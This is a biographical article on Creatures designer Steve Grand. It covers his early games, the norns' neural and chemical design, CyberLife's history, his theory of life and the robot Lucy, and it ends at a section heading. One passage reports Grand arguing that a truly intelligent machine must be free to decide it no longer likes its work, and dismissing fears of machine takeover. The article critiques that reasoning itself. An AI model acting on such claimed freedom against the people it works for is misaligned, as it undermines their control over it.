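# Steve Grand: from Creatures designer to independent artificial-life researcher

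## Teaching himself to program, 1978 to 1992

Steve Grand (born 12 February 1958) is a British programmer best known for designing *Creatures* (1996), a computer game whose animals ran on simulated brain cells, chemicals and genes. He later built a robot named Lucy, wrote two books about making life and minds, and moved to Arizona, where he is still working on Phantasia, a more ambitious set of simulated animals. On the project's website, *Φαντασία*, Grand describes himself as part biologist, part computer scientist and part game developer, and says he has been fascinated by "the computational nature of life" for roughly half a century.

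Grand's career is interesting mostly because he has backed one idea for so long and has tried to test it by building things. The idea is that a mind has to grow out of a body, and that an engineer who wants to build a mind must first assemble the body from small, stupid parts. In *About me*, the autobiographical page of the same website, Grand gives his test for such ideas: "If they work, I was right, and if they don't, I was wrong." The test is less clear-cut than it sounds. About a million people played *Creatures*, and many grew fond of its animals, but people grow fond of cartoon characters too, so sales and affection are weak evidence for the theory.

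### Assembling an animal and scripting one

Artificial life is the study and building of systems, often software, that reproduce the processes of living things. Most animals in computer games reproduce only the look of behaviour, because the programmer decides what the animal should do and writes a rule that makes it do that.

*The Brain in the Machine*, a How We Get To Next magazine article about Grand's later work, gives the example of a simulated animal that has to urinate. A scripted program would start a timer when the animal drinks and play the right animation when the timer runs out. Grand would instead simulate the production of waste inside the body, so that drinking eventually results in a message to the animal's brain, which then has to notice the message and act on it.

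For the first few minutes a player might not be able to tell the two animals apart. The differences would show up in cases that nobody planned for. An animal with a working bladder and a working brain could put the matter off because something was chasing it, or go more often because it had drunk more, or fall ill because a chemical reaction had gone wrong. A programmer working with timers would have to think of each of these and write a rule for it. (The timer has its attractions, of course. It is quick to write and it always does what the designer wanted.)

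The assembled animal is supposed to show emergence, which is behaviour of a whole that arises from its interacting parts and is not itself programmed. Grand told an interviewer in Salon's *The emotional machine* (2002) that for *Creatures* he had written the rules for being a nerve cell, a chemical reaction and a gene. He then joined large numbers of these together, and the behaviour came out of the network. He said that "nothing inside the computer program knows what it is to be a creature". He thinks real animals work the same way. In a column for Times Higher Education after his OBE of 2000, he described living things as what emerges when enough of the right components, each mindless and mechanical by itself, come together in the right configuration.

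Programmed and emergent behaviour are harder to separate than these statements suggest, because somebody has to choose the parts and the wiring. *About me* states that none of the behaviour of the norns, the main species in *Creatures*, was programmed in. But *The AI of Creatures* (Zucconi, 2020) counts 19 "instincts" in the genes of a first-generation norn. Each one triggers a reward or a punishment for a particular action in a particular situation, and one of them rewards eating when hungry. So no line of code makes a hungry norn eat, but the designer has strongly biased it towards eating. Emergence in Grand's systems is better treated as a matter of degree, judged by how much he put into each one by hand.

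### Two A levels and a soldering iron

Grand started without a relevant qualification, as he likes to point out. *The self-taught star* (1998), a short profile in Times Higher Education, says he has only two A levels, the exams English pupils take at about eighteen. Pupils hoping to go to university usually take three. He enjoyed the school science laboratories, where he crystallised DNA and remembers "running amok with radioactivity". The profile calls him a self-taught biologist. In his own column, Grand describes himself as a boy who preferred machines to company and stayed indoors with a chemistry set.

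In a harsher account of his schooling, How We Get To Next has him "flunk out of school" in a cathedral town in the West Country. That is hard to reconcile with his A levels, which pupils take at the end of school. Salon's 1998 profile, which is older by well over a decade, quotes Grand calling himself a "college dropout". The most likely explanation is that How We Get To Next mistakenly changed college to school.

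Grand trained to be a primary school teacher. The only sources for this period are his own accounts, which agree in substance. In *About me* he says that he was terrified of children (and of adults) and soon abandoned the profession. In the Salon interview he says that he was lazy at it and hated standing up in front of people. Neither account makes clear whether he finished the course. He told Salon that he had never been attracted to teaching itself, but wanted to know about children's minds and how people grow and develop. When teaching didn't work out, he reasoned that if he couldn't teach children to learn things, he might be able to teach computers to.

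Grand's account connects the classroom to *Creatures* perhaps a little too neatly. He gave the interview while building Lucy, a robot that he hoped would learn as a baby does, so he had good reason to remember his twenties as preparation for that work. His interest in child development is still plausible, because it explains why someone who disliked speaking to a room would choose teaching as a career.

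Grand got his first computer in 1978, the year he turned twenty. He writes that he built it, in a far more literal sense than people mean when they build a PC today. According to Salon, he spent his girlfriend's life savings on a computer and taught himself to program it. Both accounts could be true, since many of the first microcomputers were sold as a circuit board and a bag of components. He doesn't name the machine in either account.

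Microcomputers had only just appeared in 1978, and hardly anyone could have taught Grand to use one, so teaching himself to program was less eccentric than it may sound now. More unusually, he kept the habit after it stopped being necessary. *Man in the street sheds light on AI* (2004), a Times Higher Education review of his second book, reports that he still presented himself as a self-taught "man in the street" who worked out what he needed from first principles rather than from the authorities on artificial intelligence. The reviewer thought his OBE somewhat undermined this image.

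### Spreadsheets for five-year-olds, and a housefly

Grand wrote his first programs for the pupils he had been unable to face in person. *About me* lists a series of educational applications, including word processors and spreadsheets for five-year-olds. He writes that they were often the first of their kind, but adds that most software was in 1978. A word processor for a child who can barely read is hard to design, because a manual is no help and the child has to be able to understand the program from the screen. Grand doesn't name any of these products, and his account is the only evidence for them, with no publisher's record or review to support it.

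Next, or at about the same time, Grand wrote adventure games, in which the player moves through a story by exploring and solving puzzles. He wrote some of them for the BBC to accompany a television history series. He says that the games drew, "in computer science terms", on his observations of a housefly washing its face.

Grand doesn't explain what he took from the fly or how it ended up in a program about history, so what follows is a guess. A fly cleans itself by repeating a few movements, such as wiping its head with its front legs and then rubbing the legs together. This looks deliberate, but each movement could have its own simple trigger, with no plan for the whole wash anywhere in the fly. A programmer who noticed this could build an adventure game character from short routines that each wait for their own cue, without a master script for the whole scene. On that reading, the housefly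 would be an early step towards the assembled animals of *Creatures*. But the reading relies on knowing what Grand did afterwards, and he may have meant something quite different.

The educational work ended when the company that employed him broke up. Grand calls the break-up unfortunate and says it turned him into a games programmer by accident. He does not name the company or say when it broke up. His published recollections give almost no dates between the computer of 1978 and the games of the early 1990s, so any firm chronology of these years is doubtful.

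### Robin Hood and Rome

Grand's games are better documented, because other people have written about them. He designed two, *The Adventures of Robin Hood* and *Rome: Pathway to Power*, for Millennium Interactive, the Cambridge company that later developed *Creatures*. According to an article on talonbrave.info by an enthusiast who took apart an early *Creatures* prototype, *Robin Hood* came out a little over a year before Grand's first written pitch for *Creatures* in November 1992, and *Rome* came out less than a year before it. That puts *Robin Hood* in the autumn of 1991 and *Rome* almost certainly in 1992.

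In *Robin Hood* the player robs the rich to give to the poor, gathers a band in Sherwood Forest, rescues peasants and fights the sheriff's men, mostly with a bow. The game database VGDB classes it as an action role-playing game and compares its screen to that of *Populous*, an earlier hit. Both games have an isometric view, so the player looks down on the landscape at a slant and can watch several characters at once. Millennium reused the interface for *Rome*.

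The other characters connect *Robin Hood* with Grand's later work. According to talonbrave.info, the design is open-ended, and a player can ignore the main objective and wander about while the inhabitants get on with their own affairs. Robin begins with the reputation of a villain, and according to VGDB, heroic deeds raise his popularity among the other characters until the public sees him as a hero. A good part of the game therefore consists of changing what the population thinks of Robin, and it ends when he kills the sheriff.

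Neither description explains how Grand programmed the characters to do this. A programmer can make a villager seem to lead his own life by writing him a timetable, and can make the public fickle with one number that goes up for a rescue and down for a murder. Both would be scripting in the sense explained above. The villager would be autonomous, in that he doesn't wait for the player, but his behaviour would not be emergent, because somebody wrote it down beforehand. Grand may have done something subtler (the housefly suggests that he had been thinking about such things for years), but no evidence of it has surfaced. talonbrave.info calls both games very different from *Creatures* and credits *Robin Hood* only as a first step into simulation, which seems about right. By 1992 Grand demonstrably had a taste for worlds that carry on without the player, but the simulated brains and chemistry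 came later.

Grand remembers his games of this period as "quite innovative and successful for their time", but gives no sales figures. An American publisher thought *Rome* worth selling, which is some outside support for his claim.

### Maxis

The publisher was Maxis, then the most interesting game company for anyone with Grand's inclinations. Its co-founder Will Wright had designed *SimCity*, an urban-planning game released in early 1989. According to The Digital Antiquarian's *The Life and Times of Maxis, Part 1* (2026), *Time* magazine was impressed enough to print its first computer-game review within weeks, and Wright became a minor celebrity. He later said that the game had appealed to people who were not necessarily interested in dragons, history or sports. Maxis had shown that a simulation without much of a plot could find a large adult audience.

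Maxis had also turned to artificial life before Grand did. In April 1992 it wrote to the Boston Computer Museum to offer a forthcoming game, *SimLife*, as an exhibit (Maxis, 1992). Players would control an ecosystem, including its plants, animals, climate and physical laws. The letter described the game as "based on artificial life technology", with creatures that could evolve to suit their environment. Four years later, in a technical report on *Creatures*, Grand, Cliff and Malhotra (1996) acknowledged *SimLife* as one of the first entertainment software products that a publisher had explicitly promoted as drawing on artificial life research.

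When Maxis wanted to work with Grand again after *Rome*, as he recalls in *About me*, he suggested the idea that became *Creatures*. Maxis was already convinced that simulated organisms could sell. *SimLife* gave the player a whole ecosystem to manage, whereas Grand wanted to build a single animal out of simulated biological parts.

Evidence besides Grand's memory shows that Maxis was involved. The prototype examined on talonbrave.info, a build from March 1994, mentions a Maxis version alongside the Millennium one. In his development diary of the time, Grand refers to a partner only as "M", whom the article takes to be Maxis. If that is correct, Maxis was involved from at least March 1993 until April 1994, when it cancelled and left Millennium to look for another American distributor. The order of events in late 1992 is less certain. *Rome* was under a year old when Grand wrote his first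 pitch, so Maxis would have had to take on the game, like it and ask for more within a few months. That is quite possible, but Grand's recollection is the only evidence that the request came before the idea.

Grand's newspaper column has a different emphasis. It says he set out in 1992 to create life in software "under the cunning disguise of writing a computer game", which makes the publisher seem merely a convenience. The two accounts can both be true, since Grand may have had the idea for years but not written it down until somebody asked him for a game.

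Grand wrote two pitches for the game in November 1992, and the later one was closer to the game that eventually appeared. One early title was "Little Computer Ewoks", after the furry forest-dwellers of the *Star Wars* films. Zucconi says it seemed too derivative and was replaced by "Small Furry Creatures". According to the fan-maintained Creatures Wiki, work began at Millennium by the end of the year on a version for DOS, the text-based operating system that most PCs then ran. Grand expected the project to take nine months.

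## Creatures and CyberLife Technology, 1992 to 1999

The nine months turned into four years, and the game changed a good deal in that time. Grand wrote in his newspaper column that it took five years, but he had started in late 1992 and the game went on sale in Britain on 11 November 1996.

In March 1994 *Creatures* was still a DOS program called *Small Furry Creatures*. *Creatures 0* (Malkin, 2021), a fan-site announcement of the prototype's recovery, describes a far more goal-driven game in which the player trained a creature and guided it across the map to a finishing point. Grand later published his design notes from these years. *Steve Grand's Creatures Archive!* (TreeSprite, 2003) lists a programming diary, a piece called "I am Ron's Brain" (Ron was the first norn) and a "Mythography" covering the climate, geography and legends of the norns' world. Grand offered the notes as an explanation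 of the game's "strange mishmash of elements". He had wanted a world full of English and Norse myth, while others at Millennium were pushing for a conventional adventure game. He eventually cut back the mythology and presented the game as a hobby, like keeping pets. That gave him a commercial reason to include genes, since people who keep animals often want to breed them.

Toby Simpson, who produced *Creatures*, said in an interview with Jenkins (1998), in *From Creatures to Androids*, that work on the game's underlying systems began in 1993 but that the team did not develop the brain model until early 1995. If he remembered correctly, the part of the game that most interested scientists took shape in under two years.

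Grand was the main designer and programmer, according to the Creatures Wiki, and he created the neural network. Dave Cliff, an artificial-life researcher at the University of Sussex, came in from outside to judge whether the animals deserved to be called artificial life. In *The Creatures are coming*, a pre-release report in The Independent, he said of Millennium's claims, "I must admit I didn't believe it." The norns' neural networks changed his mind, and he joined the project as a consultant, which makes his later praise less independent. Anil Malhotra of Millennium wrote the technical report on the game with Grand and Cliff, but the report doesn't describe Malhotra's part in the work.

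### Inside a norn

The norns live in Albia, a world of caves, islands and beaches seen from the side. Millennium built it as a physical model and photographed it to save money on artwork. The player appears in it as a hand, which can carry objects and stroke or slap a norn. The technical report *Creatures* (Grand, Cliff and Malhotra, 1996) explains how the norns work.

A norn's brain has about 1,000 neurons and 5,000 connections. (Zucconi counts 952 neurons in the finished game. The Independent printed 3,000, which is hard to reconcile with either figure.) The neurons are divided into nine lobes, which are groups of neurons with the same properties. Each neuron holds a number that incoming signals raise or lower and that returns to a resting value when the signals stop. The further the number is from that value, the faster it returns, which keeps the network stable. The brain had to be small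 because, with ten norns in the world, a home PC of 1996 had to process about 20,000 neurons and 100,000 connections a second, or about two updates per brain each second, while also drawing the screen.

When a hungry norn has some food and a ball in its line of sight, a neuron for each class of object switches on, but the norn receives no image of either. An attention lobe adds up these signals over time, and its cells inhibit one another until one class of object wins. The player can influence the outcome by waving the hand about or typing an object's name. The norn then fixes its gaze on the winning object and directs its next action at it. This limits the norn to thoughts of the form "push food", which cannot specify who is pushing, but it means the network only has to process one object at a time.

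A perception lobe collects about 128 inputs, including the norn's hunger, whether the object is near and whether the player has just slapped it. Next come 640 concept cells. Each one watches between one and four inputs and fires only when all of them are active, so a single cell might come to represent "I am hungry, I am looking at food and it is within reach". The brain has no room for a cell for every such situation. The number of ways to pick one, two, three or four inputs out of 128 is

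128 + 8,128 + 341,376 + 10,668,000 = 11,017,632

which is about 17,000 combinations for every cell. In Zucconi's description of the finished game a concept cell has at most three inputs. That brings the total down to 349,632, still more than 500 per cell.

Most of these combinations never occur or don't matter, so the brain is designed to keep only the useful ones. Concept cells start with random wiring and connect to patterns as the norn meets them. A cell keeps its connections if it is repeatedly involved in reinforcement, the strengthening or weakening of a link between a situation and an action after reward or punishment. Unused connections weaken, and at zero strength they detach and become free to connect to a new input. Grand and his colleagues admit to several problems with this scheme but judge that it works overall. They also built a mechanism that made cells compete to represent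 a pattern, but left it disconnected because it caused problems.

The concept cells feed 16 decision cells, each of which represents one possible action. The finished game uses 11 of these actions, besides doing nothing. Each decision cell adds up the signals from its excitatory connections and subtracts those from its inhibitory ones, and the norn performs the action whose cell is firing most strongly. Eating, for instance, is "push" aimed at food. The movement is scripted, so the norn learns only when to perform it.

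This arrangement also lets a norn apply old lessons to new situations, because a cell for a small combination fires in any situation that includes that combination. In the paper's example, a norn meets something big and green with staring eyes for the first time. It has had bad experiences kissing things with staring eyes and hitting big green things, so it is less inclined to kiss or hit this one.

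### Learning to eat when hungry

Each connection to a decision cell has two weights. The short-term weight sets the strength of the signal and changes sharply after a reward or a punishment. It then moves back towards the long-term weight, while the long-term weight moves more slowly towards it. One bad experience therefore puts a norn off an action at once, but it takes several to change the norn's long-term tendency. Because rewards often arrive late, a connection that has just helped to choose an action stays sensitive to them for a while.

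Reward and punishment are themselves chemicals. In a norn, a chemical is only an arbitrary number from 0 to 255 with a concentration attached, and the genes determine which chemicals react. Emitters release chemicals in response to events in the brain or the senses, and receptors let chemicals act on the brain and body in turn. A drive is a need such as hunger or pain, represented by the level of one chemical. Two reactions link drives to learning:

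DriveRaiser → Drive + Punishment

DriveReducer + Drive → Reward

The second reaction can occur only if some of the drive is already present. For example, suppose that a meal releases 20 units of a hunger reducer and 5 units of a chemical that raises sleepiness, and that all reactions run to completion at a one-to-one ratio. These numbers do not come from the game.

| Hunger before the meal | Reward | Punishment | Net effect |
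|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 5 | +15 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The very hungry norn gets the full reward. In the full norn, the hunger reducer has nothing to react with, so the norn is only punished for becoming sleepier. If eating did not make norns sleepier, a full norn would learn nothing from it.

The norn still has to attach these results to the right situations. For example, one concept cell might represent "food within reach" and another "hungry, and food within reach". Eating when hungry strengthens the excitatory links from both cells to the eating action, but eating when full strengthens only the inhibitory link from the first cell, because the second is inactive. If the norn keeps eating when full, the first cell eventually inhibits eating, while the second still promotes it whenever the norn is hungry. Grand and colleagues note that this kind of learning works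 only if the cell for the more specific situation fires more strongly.

Norns also get help from their inborn instincts, which, according to Zucconi, their brains process during sleep. One of the 19 instincts rewards eating when hungry, and 11 reward a norn for doing what the player has told it to do. A good part of a norn's apparent willingness to be taught is therefore genetic.

A norn has about 320 genes, most of which describe structures such as lobes, receptors and reactions. No gene stands for fearlessness or strength. When norns reproduce, the program cuts and joins the parents' genes at the boundaries between them, sometimes dropping or duplicating one by mistake, and adds a few random mutations. Grand designed the format so that any byte inside a gene could change to any other value without crashing the program, though the resulting norn might be hopeless. Some genes switch on only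 at a certain age, which is how norns reach puberty and die of old age.

### "Strong" artificial life

In the technical report, Grand and colleagues call the brain model "not an ambitious one" and its learning "primitively Behaviorist", meaning that it explains behaviour by reward and punishment alone. The psychologists Dickinson and Balleine later described the same limit when they called norns habit machines. A norn that walks over to food and eats it has only learned to respond in that way to that situation, and nothing in its brain represents the result it seems to want.

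Grand and his co-authors describe the norns' senses as "semi-symbolic". A norn never has to learn what food looks like, because the designers had already divided its world into categories such as food, toys and lifts, and given it a neuron for each. This is a significant concession, because making those divisions is much of the difficulty of having a mind in a body. They also concede that the digestion and the immune system weren't strictly necessary, and that they included such things because the public would expect them, although the drive chemicals do have a real function in the brain.

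They had no measurements either. They wrote that the project was engineering and that "sales figures will be our results". They had seen norns apparently cooperate over a ball, and chases that looked like "unrequited love", but they found it very difficult to tell how much of this was genuine and how much came from the observer's tendency to see human behaviour in the norns. Simpson was less cautious in The Independent, saying that the team hadn't specifically programmed any of the norns' behavioural traits. But two of the instincts in Zucconi's list reward male norns for courting and mating with females, so the chases may be partly a result of the team's design.

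Grand and his co-authors wrote that one could plausibly argue that norns qualify as "strong" artificial life, meaning that they are actual instances of life and not only models of it. A norn coordinates its perception and action over long periods, maintains its energy and can survive to reproduce. The co-authors declined to make the claim together, but Grand went further on his own. *Creatures*, a Stanford University page on the game's history, quotes him in *New Scientist* in 2000 as "happy to call them alive", because one could describe any self-reproducing or metabolic system that way.

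That definition is broad enough to include computer viruses, which also reproduce. The philosopher Margaret Boden rejected the claim in 2003 for a better reason. A living thing's metabolism builds and maintains its body, whereas a norn's chemistry only steers its behaviour, and its body is a set of pictures that needs no upkeep. Zucconi quotes Richard Dawkins as saying in 1998 that norns were "more a cunning illusion than living beings". Boden's objection seems right for the norns of 1996, but it leaves open whether a later simulation could overcome it.

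### Owners, breeders and torturers

Creatures sold well. According to The Independent, the distributor, Warner, expected to sell half a million copies in Britain and Europe before the American release. Warner's forecast was too high, at least at first. In July 1997, just before the American release, the company claimed 250,000 installations. Times Higher Education put sales at 600,000 in October 1998, and in early 2000 Grand wrote of almost a million enthusiasts. By then two sequels had come out, so his figure may cover the whole series.

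*The gene genies*, an article in the teachers' magazine Tes, reports that shortly after the launch a user worked out where one gene ended and the next began. Players were soon cutting genes out of the grendels, the game's villains, and splicing them into norns. The company responded by selling a genome editor. Simpson told Jenkins that the editor had sold well over 1,000 copies in under three months, which surprised him given how specialised it was, and that he knew of more than 250 websites about the game. He also told Tes about a nine-year-old girl who wanted to know why norns had only one set of genes when people have two.

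The game was less successful as an experiment in evolution. Grand and colleagues had hoped that millions of norns on home computers would form a "digital biodiversity reserve", in which researchers could watch local populations diverge and even develop dialects. On a mailing list in December 1999, a sceptic objected that each population was too small for evolution to work properly. If it did work, the sceptic added, it would favour norns that needed no food and lived for ever, because the simulated biology allowed such mutations. Elizabeth Childs (1999) replied in *Re: Creatures game*, praising players' control over the genome and mentioning that they could already download immortal norns. She was describing good breeding by players, in which natural selection had little part.

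Players' feelings about the norns were strong enough to cause trouble. When one fan set up a website about ways to torture them, he received a lot of hate mail, and the online community shut him out for a long time. Others opened websites offering rehabilitation and adoption for the victims. The Creatures Wiki quotes Grand as saying he was secretly pleased, because the site made people ask whether torturing norns was really cruelty. He also thought that anyone who believed a norn was in some sense alive and still did something disgusting to it was "probably sick". Grand's mother cried when a crash wiped out two norns he was showing her, and he took this as the best sign he had ever had that the program was on the right track.

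The sequel, *Creatures 2*, was a slightly more direct test of Grand's approach. It came out in September 1998 with simulated organs and about twice as many genes. Simpson told Jenkins that the norns' behaviour seemed more real as the team added detail to their insides, even where nobody fully understood why. Grand's theory predicts this, but it was the impression of a producer with a commercial interest in the game, and some players found the new norns frustrating until they installed a different genome and bred a few generations.

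Scientists were interested in any case. In September 1998 the company sponsored Digital Biota 2, a conference at Magdalene College, Cambridge. According to Times Higher Education, the speakers included Dawkins, Boden, the novelist Douglas Adams and Chris Langton, who had organised the first conference on artificial life. This is almost certainly the conference that Grand remembers co-organising around this time. He writes that he invited many of his intellectual heroes and, to his amazement, they all came.

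### From Millennium to Creature Labs

"CyberLife" was at first Millennium's name for the techniques behind *Creatures*, and became the name of a company when Millennium split. In July 1997 Sony bought the 50-person games division for around $10 million, as Tech Monitor reported at the time, and put a further $3 million into artificial-life research. Some histories of the series date the sale to 1998. The artificial-life group stayed in Cambridge under Millennium's former executives and became CyberLife Technology Ltd. It kept *Creatures*, planned to hire about 30 people and looked for other uses for its methods, such as traffic lights that could adapt to traffic.

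The most striking of these was military. In May 1998 Simpson told Jenkins that the company was working for the Ministry of Defence on unmanned aircraft, and exploring whether artificial organisms could pilot them. He gave no results. He also described the firm's long-term goal of putting human intelligence inside a computer by 2020, which it called its 20-20 vision. That goal was far beyond a brain of 1,000 neurons that its own designers called unambitious.

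Grand never owned CyberLife, although several accounts treat all this as his private venture and Times Higher Education called it "Steve Grand's company" in 1998. He had designed *Creatures* as an employee of Millennium, and he later described himself as "just an employee", although he held some share options. According to the Creatures Wiki, he became Director of Technology soon after the game's release. Grand says he was a board member and chief technology officer, which is probably the same job under another name. From late 1998 he led the company's research laboratory, the Cyberlife Institute, which executives could close without his consent.

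MobyGames' database entry *Creature Labs Ltd* records that CyberLife cut itself back to its entertainment group in November 1999 and took the name Creature Labs. The entry says Grand's research team was "spun off", but Grand wrote in his column that the company had decided to make only games and had shut down his division just as he was beginning to get somewhere. He thanked "the men in grey" for the vision and patience they had shown over *Creatures*, but complained that they lacked the patience and technical understanding to go further. He left at the end of the year.

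Grand's later account compresses these events. On his autobiographical page, he writes that Creature Labs "eventually collapsed" and that his career fell through the floor, but that luckily he had just received an OBE. The honour dates from the New Year of 2000, while Creature Labs did not close until March 2003. Grand had lost his job more than three years before that, when the research division closed. The company let him take the old name with him, and he called his new business Cyberlife Research.

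## The OBE, two books and the robot Lucy, 2000 to 2006

Grand received his OBE at almost the same time as he lost his job. He jokes that, as a qualification, it "added quite substantially to my second-grade swimming certificate". The list in Times Higher Education's *New Year's honours* (2000) has him as "Stephen Grand, designer, Millennium Product, for services to the computer games industry". "Millennium Product" almost certainly refers to Millennium Products, a Design Council scheme that recognised innovative British goods. It is unlikely to be a slip for his old employer, Millennium Interactive, because the same list uses the phrase for a designer in the insect control industry. The honour was therefore for a game, and was unrelated to the research his company had just closed down.

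Cyberlife Research, the company he formed on leaving, was essentially Grand in a garage outside Bristol. In the column that announced it, he hoped it would lead to "a new breed of friendly, living technology". Over the years he held university research fellowships in cognitive science, psychology, biomimetics (engineering that borrows from biology) and creative technologies, and the Open University later gave him an honorary doctorate. According to *Steve Grand* (Nason, 2007), a long interview in which Grand looks back on this period, the psychology fellowship was at Cardiff. It was an honorary post, which is normally unpaid.

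Grand told Nason that he worked better alone. He said that if one man can dig a hole in a day, two men will take a day and a half. He was grateful for other researchers' data, but unlike an academic, he could ignore their theories.

### What counts as alive

Weidenfeld & Nicolson published Grand's first book, *Creation: Life and How to Make It*, in Britain in 2000, and Harvard University Press published it in the United States in October 2001. It was a finalist for the 2001 Aventis Prize, an award for popular science books.

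Grand has defined life several times, and the definitions don't quite agree. The Publishers Weekly review of the American edition of *Creation* quotes two: "patterns that persist by metabolizing and reproducing" and "high-order persistent phenomena, which endure through intelligent interaction with their environment". In 2002 he told Salon that his working definition was any system that manages to persist by adapting. A mule meets the Salon definition but not the first one, because it can't reproduce. The Salon definition also separates norns from computer viruses better than the one he had given *New Scientist*, because norns learn, whereas most viruses copy themselves without adapting. But it arguably counts languages and religions as alive too. Grand called it a technical definition that leaves out most of what is exciting about being alive.

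All three versions define a living thing by what it keeps doing, without mentioning what it consists of. Grand thinks that people have been obsessed with matter for three hundred years. In his view, they assume that anything real must be some kind of stuff, and because ordinary stuff seems too dull to explain a person, they conclude that people must contain magical stuff. Grand argues instead that the arrangement of the stuff matters. He told Salon that there are only ninety-odd kinds of atom, and that clay is little more than minerals and water, but that one can make endless sculptures from it.

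Karsan (2014), in *Book Review*, an investor's blog post, retells an example from *Creation* about how to write a simulation. When Grand asks intelligent people to simulate a bouncing ball, they usually produce a sine curve, because its humps look roughly like the ball's path. The alternative is to give the program a height, a speed and some physics. At each small step, gravity changes the speed and the speed changes the height. When the ball hits a surface, it reverses direction and loses a little speed.

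If the ball drops from one metre and keeps 80 per cent of its speed at each bounce (the numbers are not Grand's), it rises to 0.64 metres, then 0.41, then 0.26, because the height depends on the square of the speed. The programmer does not have to enter those heights. If the programmer then slides a table under the ball, it bounces off the table, whereas a ball following the sine curve would pass through it. Scripted and assembled animals differ in the same way.

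Neither program contains a ball, and Grand accepts that a direct simulation of life would not be alive. A simulated nerve cell is only a description of a nerve cell. But he argues that if life consists in how parts affect one another, a creature built from simulated cells can really be alive, because the relations between the cells can be real even though the cells are not.

The argument is most convincing for learning. A norn that has learned to leave something alone has really changed because of what happened to it, and it would be odd to call this only a simulation of learning. The argument is least convincing for metabolism, the subject of Margaret Boden's objection to calling norns alive, because simulated food nourishes nothing outside the simulation. The argument therefore doesn't settle the disagreement, since whether someone accepts it depends on whether they already think that life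 is a kind of arrangement or that a living thing has to build itself a material body.

The philosopher John Searle raised a similar problem for minds. He imagined a person in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding any Chinese, and concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. When Nason put Searle's view to him, Grand said "balderdash and poppycock" but immediately took it back. He agreed that it was futile to copy the outward behaviour of an intelligent system while ignoring its internal structure, and said that the results of classical AI were more like a portrait than a person. But he thinks that if physical neurons can be conscious collectively, even though no single neuron understands Chinese, simulated ones can be too.

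Searle had considered such replies when he first published the argument in 1980. He answered that simulating the brain's firing patterns would leave out whatever it is about real neurons that causes thoughts. One candidate for what is left out is quantum behaviour. Grand calls this idea a tacit form of dualism, the belief that mind is separate from ordinary matter. He may be right about quantum theories, but his objection doesn't rule out every other candidate.

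Reviewers mostly liked the book. Publishers Weekly found its case for emergence persuasive, and Kirkus Reviews (2001) called it "smoothly written and thought-provoking". A reader's review on 2think.org, *Steve Grand*, warned that anyone expecting to find that somebody had actually created life would be disappointed. Grand's own wording is a little more careful than his subtitle. According to Salon, he writes that the game was "probably the closest thing" to a new form of life that the planet had seen in four billion years. Richard Dawkins's much-quoted praise, that Grand had made the nearest approach to artificial life so far, is similarly hedged and consistent with his earlier remark that norns were a cunning illusion.

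Grand told Salon that norns are real, because being man-made doesn't make a thing less real. This is true, but critics mostly doubt whether norns are alive, not whether they are real. Grand complained to Nason that he had worked hard to answer the point philosophically, only to be told that his creatures "just plain aren't" real.

He is more tentative about the soul. He is an atheist who says he is on a spiritual journey, and he thinks people mistakenly imagine souls, too, as a kind of stuff. Salon's interviewer asked whether a dead person's soul might be the simulation of them that their friends run in memory. Grand said there could be some truth in that, but each person would then have many souls, since organisation can be copied.

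### Machines that want things

In the Salon interview, Grand also criticized the AI of 2002. He thought the field had split into two camps, each sure it had found the "magic machine". One camp chose the digital computer, and mathematicians who prized pure logic tried to make it reason. The other chose the nerve cell and hoped that enough of them, grown together "in a bucket", would become intelligent. Grand thought both camps were wrong and that nobody had any idea how the brain works.

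He said both had left out desire. Emotions let an animal measure whether its actions turned out well or badly, which it needs to do to learn from them. They also give it a reason to act. Engineers might build a computer that could speak English, but it would do nothing unless it wanted to say something. The norns' drive chemicals were his simplest version of this. He thought fear was fairly easy to represent as a chemical level, and that the clever part was recognising when to be afraid.

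Grand thought an intelligent car would be something like a horse, which knows the way home, avoids knocking people over and can refuel itself. The car would also enjoy a good drive. He argued that designers could tune a machine's emotions to its job, so that it would have no reason to envy anyone or rebel. He weakened this reassurance somewhat when the interviewer asked whether such a machine could decide that it no longer liked the work. He said it would have to be able to, since anything really intelligent must be as free as people are.

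His other argument against fearing such machines has a similar weakness. He said that if explorers found a new monkey in Borneo, no newspaper would ask whether monkeys were about to take over the world, so there was no reason to ask it about an artificial species. He expected machines with emotions to be much like lions, tigers and people. But people did take over most of the world, and Grand remarked in the same interview that they had killed off large numbers of other species. He thought machines with feelings would deserve the same rights as other living things, and added that nobody had yet worked out what those rights were, even for cows and children.

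### Why Lucy had a body

By then Grand had spent two years on a robot. He was willing to suggest that norns were alive, but he was sure they weren't conscious, and he thought they lacked imagination. A norn reacts to what is in front of it, but it has no sense of the future and can't wonder what another norn is thinking. Grand came to believe that nearly everything people value about being human depends on imagination, and he set out to discover where it comes from.

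He later explained to Nason why he thought imagination so important. By the time the brain has processed an event, the event is over, so an animal that relied on this delayed information could not catch or dodge anything. The brain therefore runs a simulation of the world slightly ahead of the senses, and this simulated world is the one people are conscious of. The brain can also run the simulation forward to make plans, consider "what if?" questions, or see things from somebody else's position. This theory proposes a purpose for consciousness but doesn't explain why there should be any experience in the simulation at all, and Grand himself said that nobody yet had any idea what consciousness is.

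Grand built a robot partly to remove the temptation to cheat. He admitted to Nason that he had cheated in *Creatures*, which was an entertainment product and had to work. He reckoned that bypassing perception, by giving the norns a ready-made signal for food, had avoided 99.9 per cent of the problems. A robot has to rely on what its camera picks up, and he compared building one to pushing a box of chocolates out of reach. Using a robot also saved effort, because a brain needs rich and messy input. The real world already provides light, sound, friction and gravity, which were too much for a computer of the time to simulate properly.

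Grand also gave the less noble reason that he was tired of hearing that his creatures weren't real. He found it "quite funny" that a robot silenced the complaint even though Lucy's neurons were as virtual as a norn's.

Grand's best argument for robots is that nobody can cheat the laws of physics, so if the robot doesn't do what the theory predicts, the theory is wrong. But a robot can also fail because of a bad motor, and Grand called Lucy's motors "crummy".

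Grand named the robot after the famous fossil hominid, according to Wilcox's (2004) Slashdot review, *Growing Up With Lucy*. The robot had the head and upper body of a baby orangutan and no legs. The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry, *'Lucy' robot developed by Steve Grand, Somerset, England, 2001-2006*, lists its materials as aluminium, copper, steel and plastic, and gives a height of half a metre and a weight of 2.5 kilograms. In a short Gizmodo notice, *Boffin Builds World’s Ugliest Robot*, Johnson reports that it had five processors and quotes Grand's reason for choosing an ape: "imagine how scary it would be if she looked like a human baby."

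When Grand spoke to Salon, Lucy had no brain, and he was still working on the theory. He planned to build the brain from simulated nerve cells and chemicals, like a norn's but far more complex, and hoped to end up with something like the mind of a four-month-old baby.

### One circuit for many jobs
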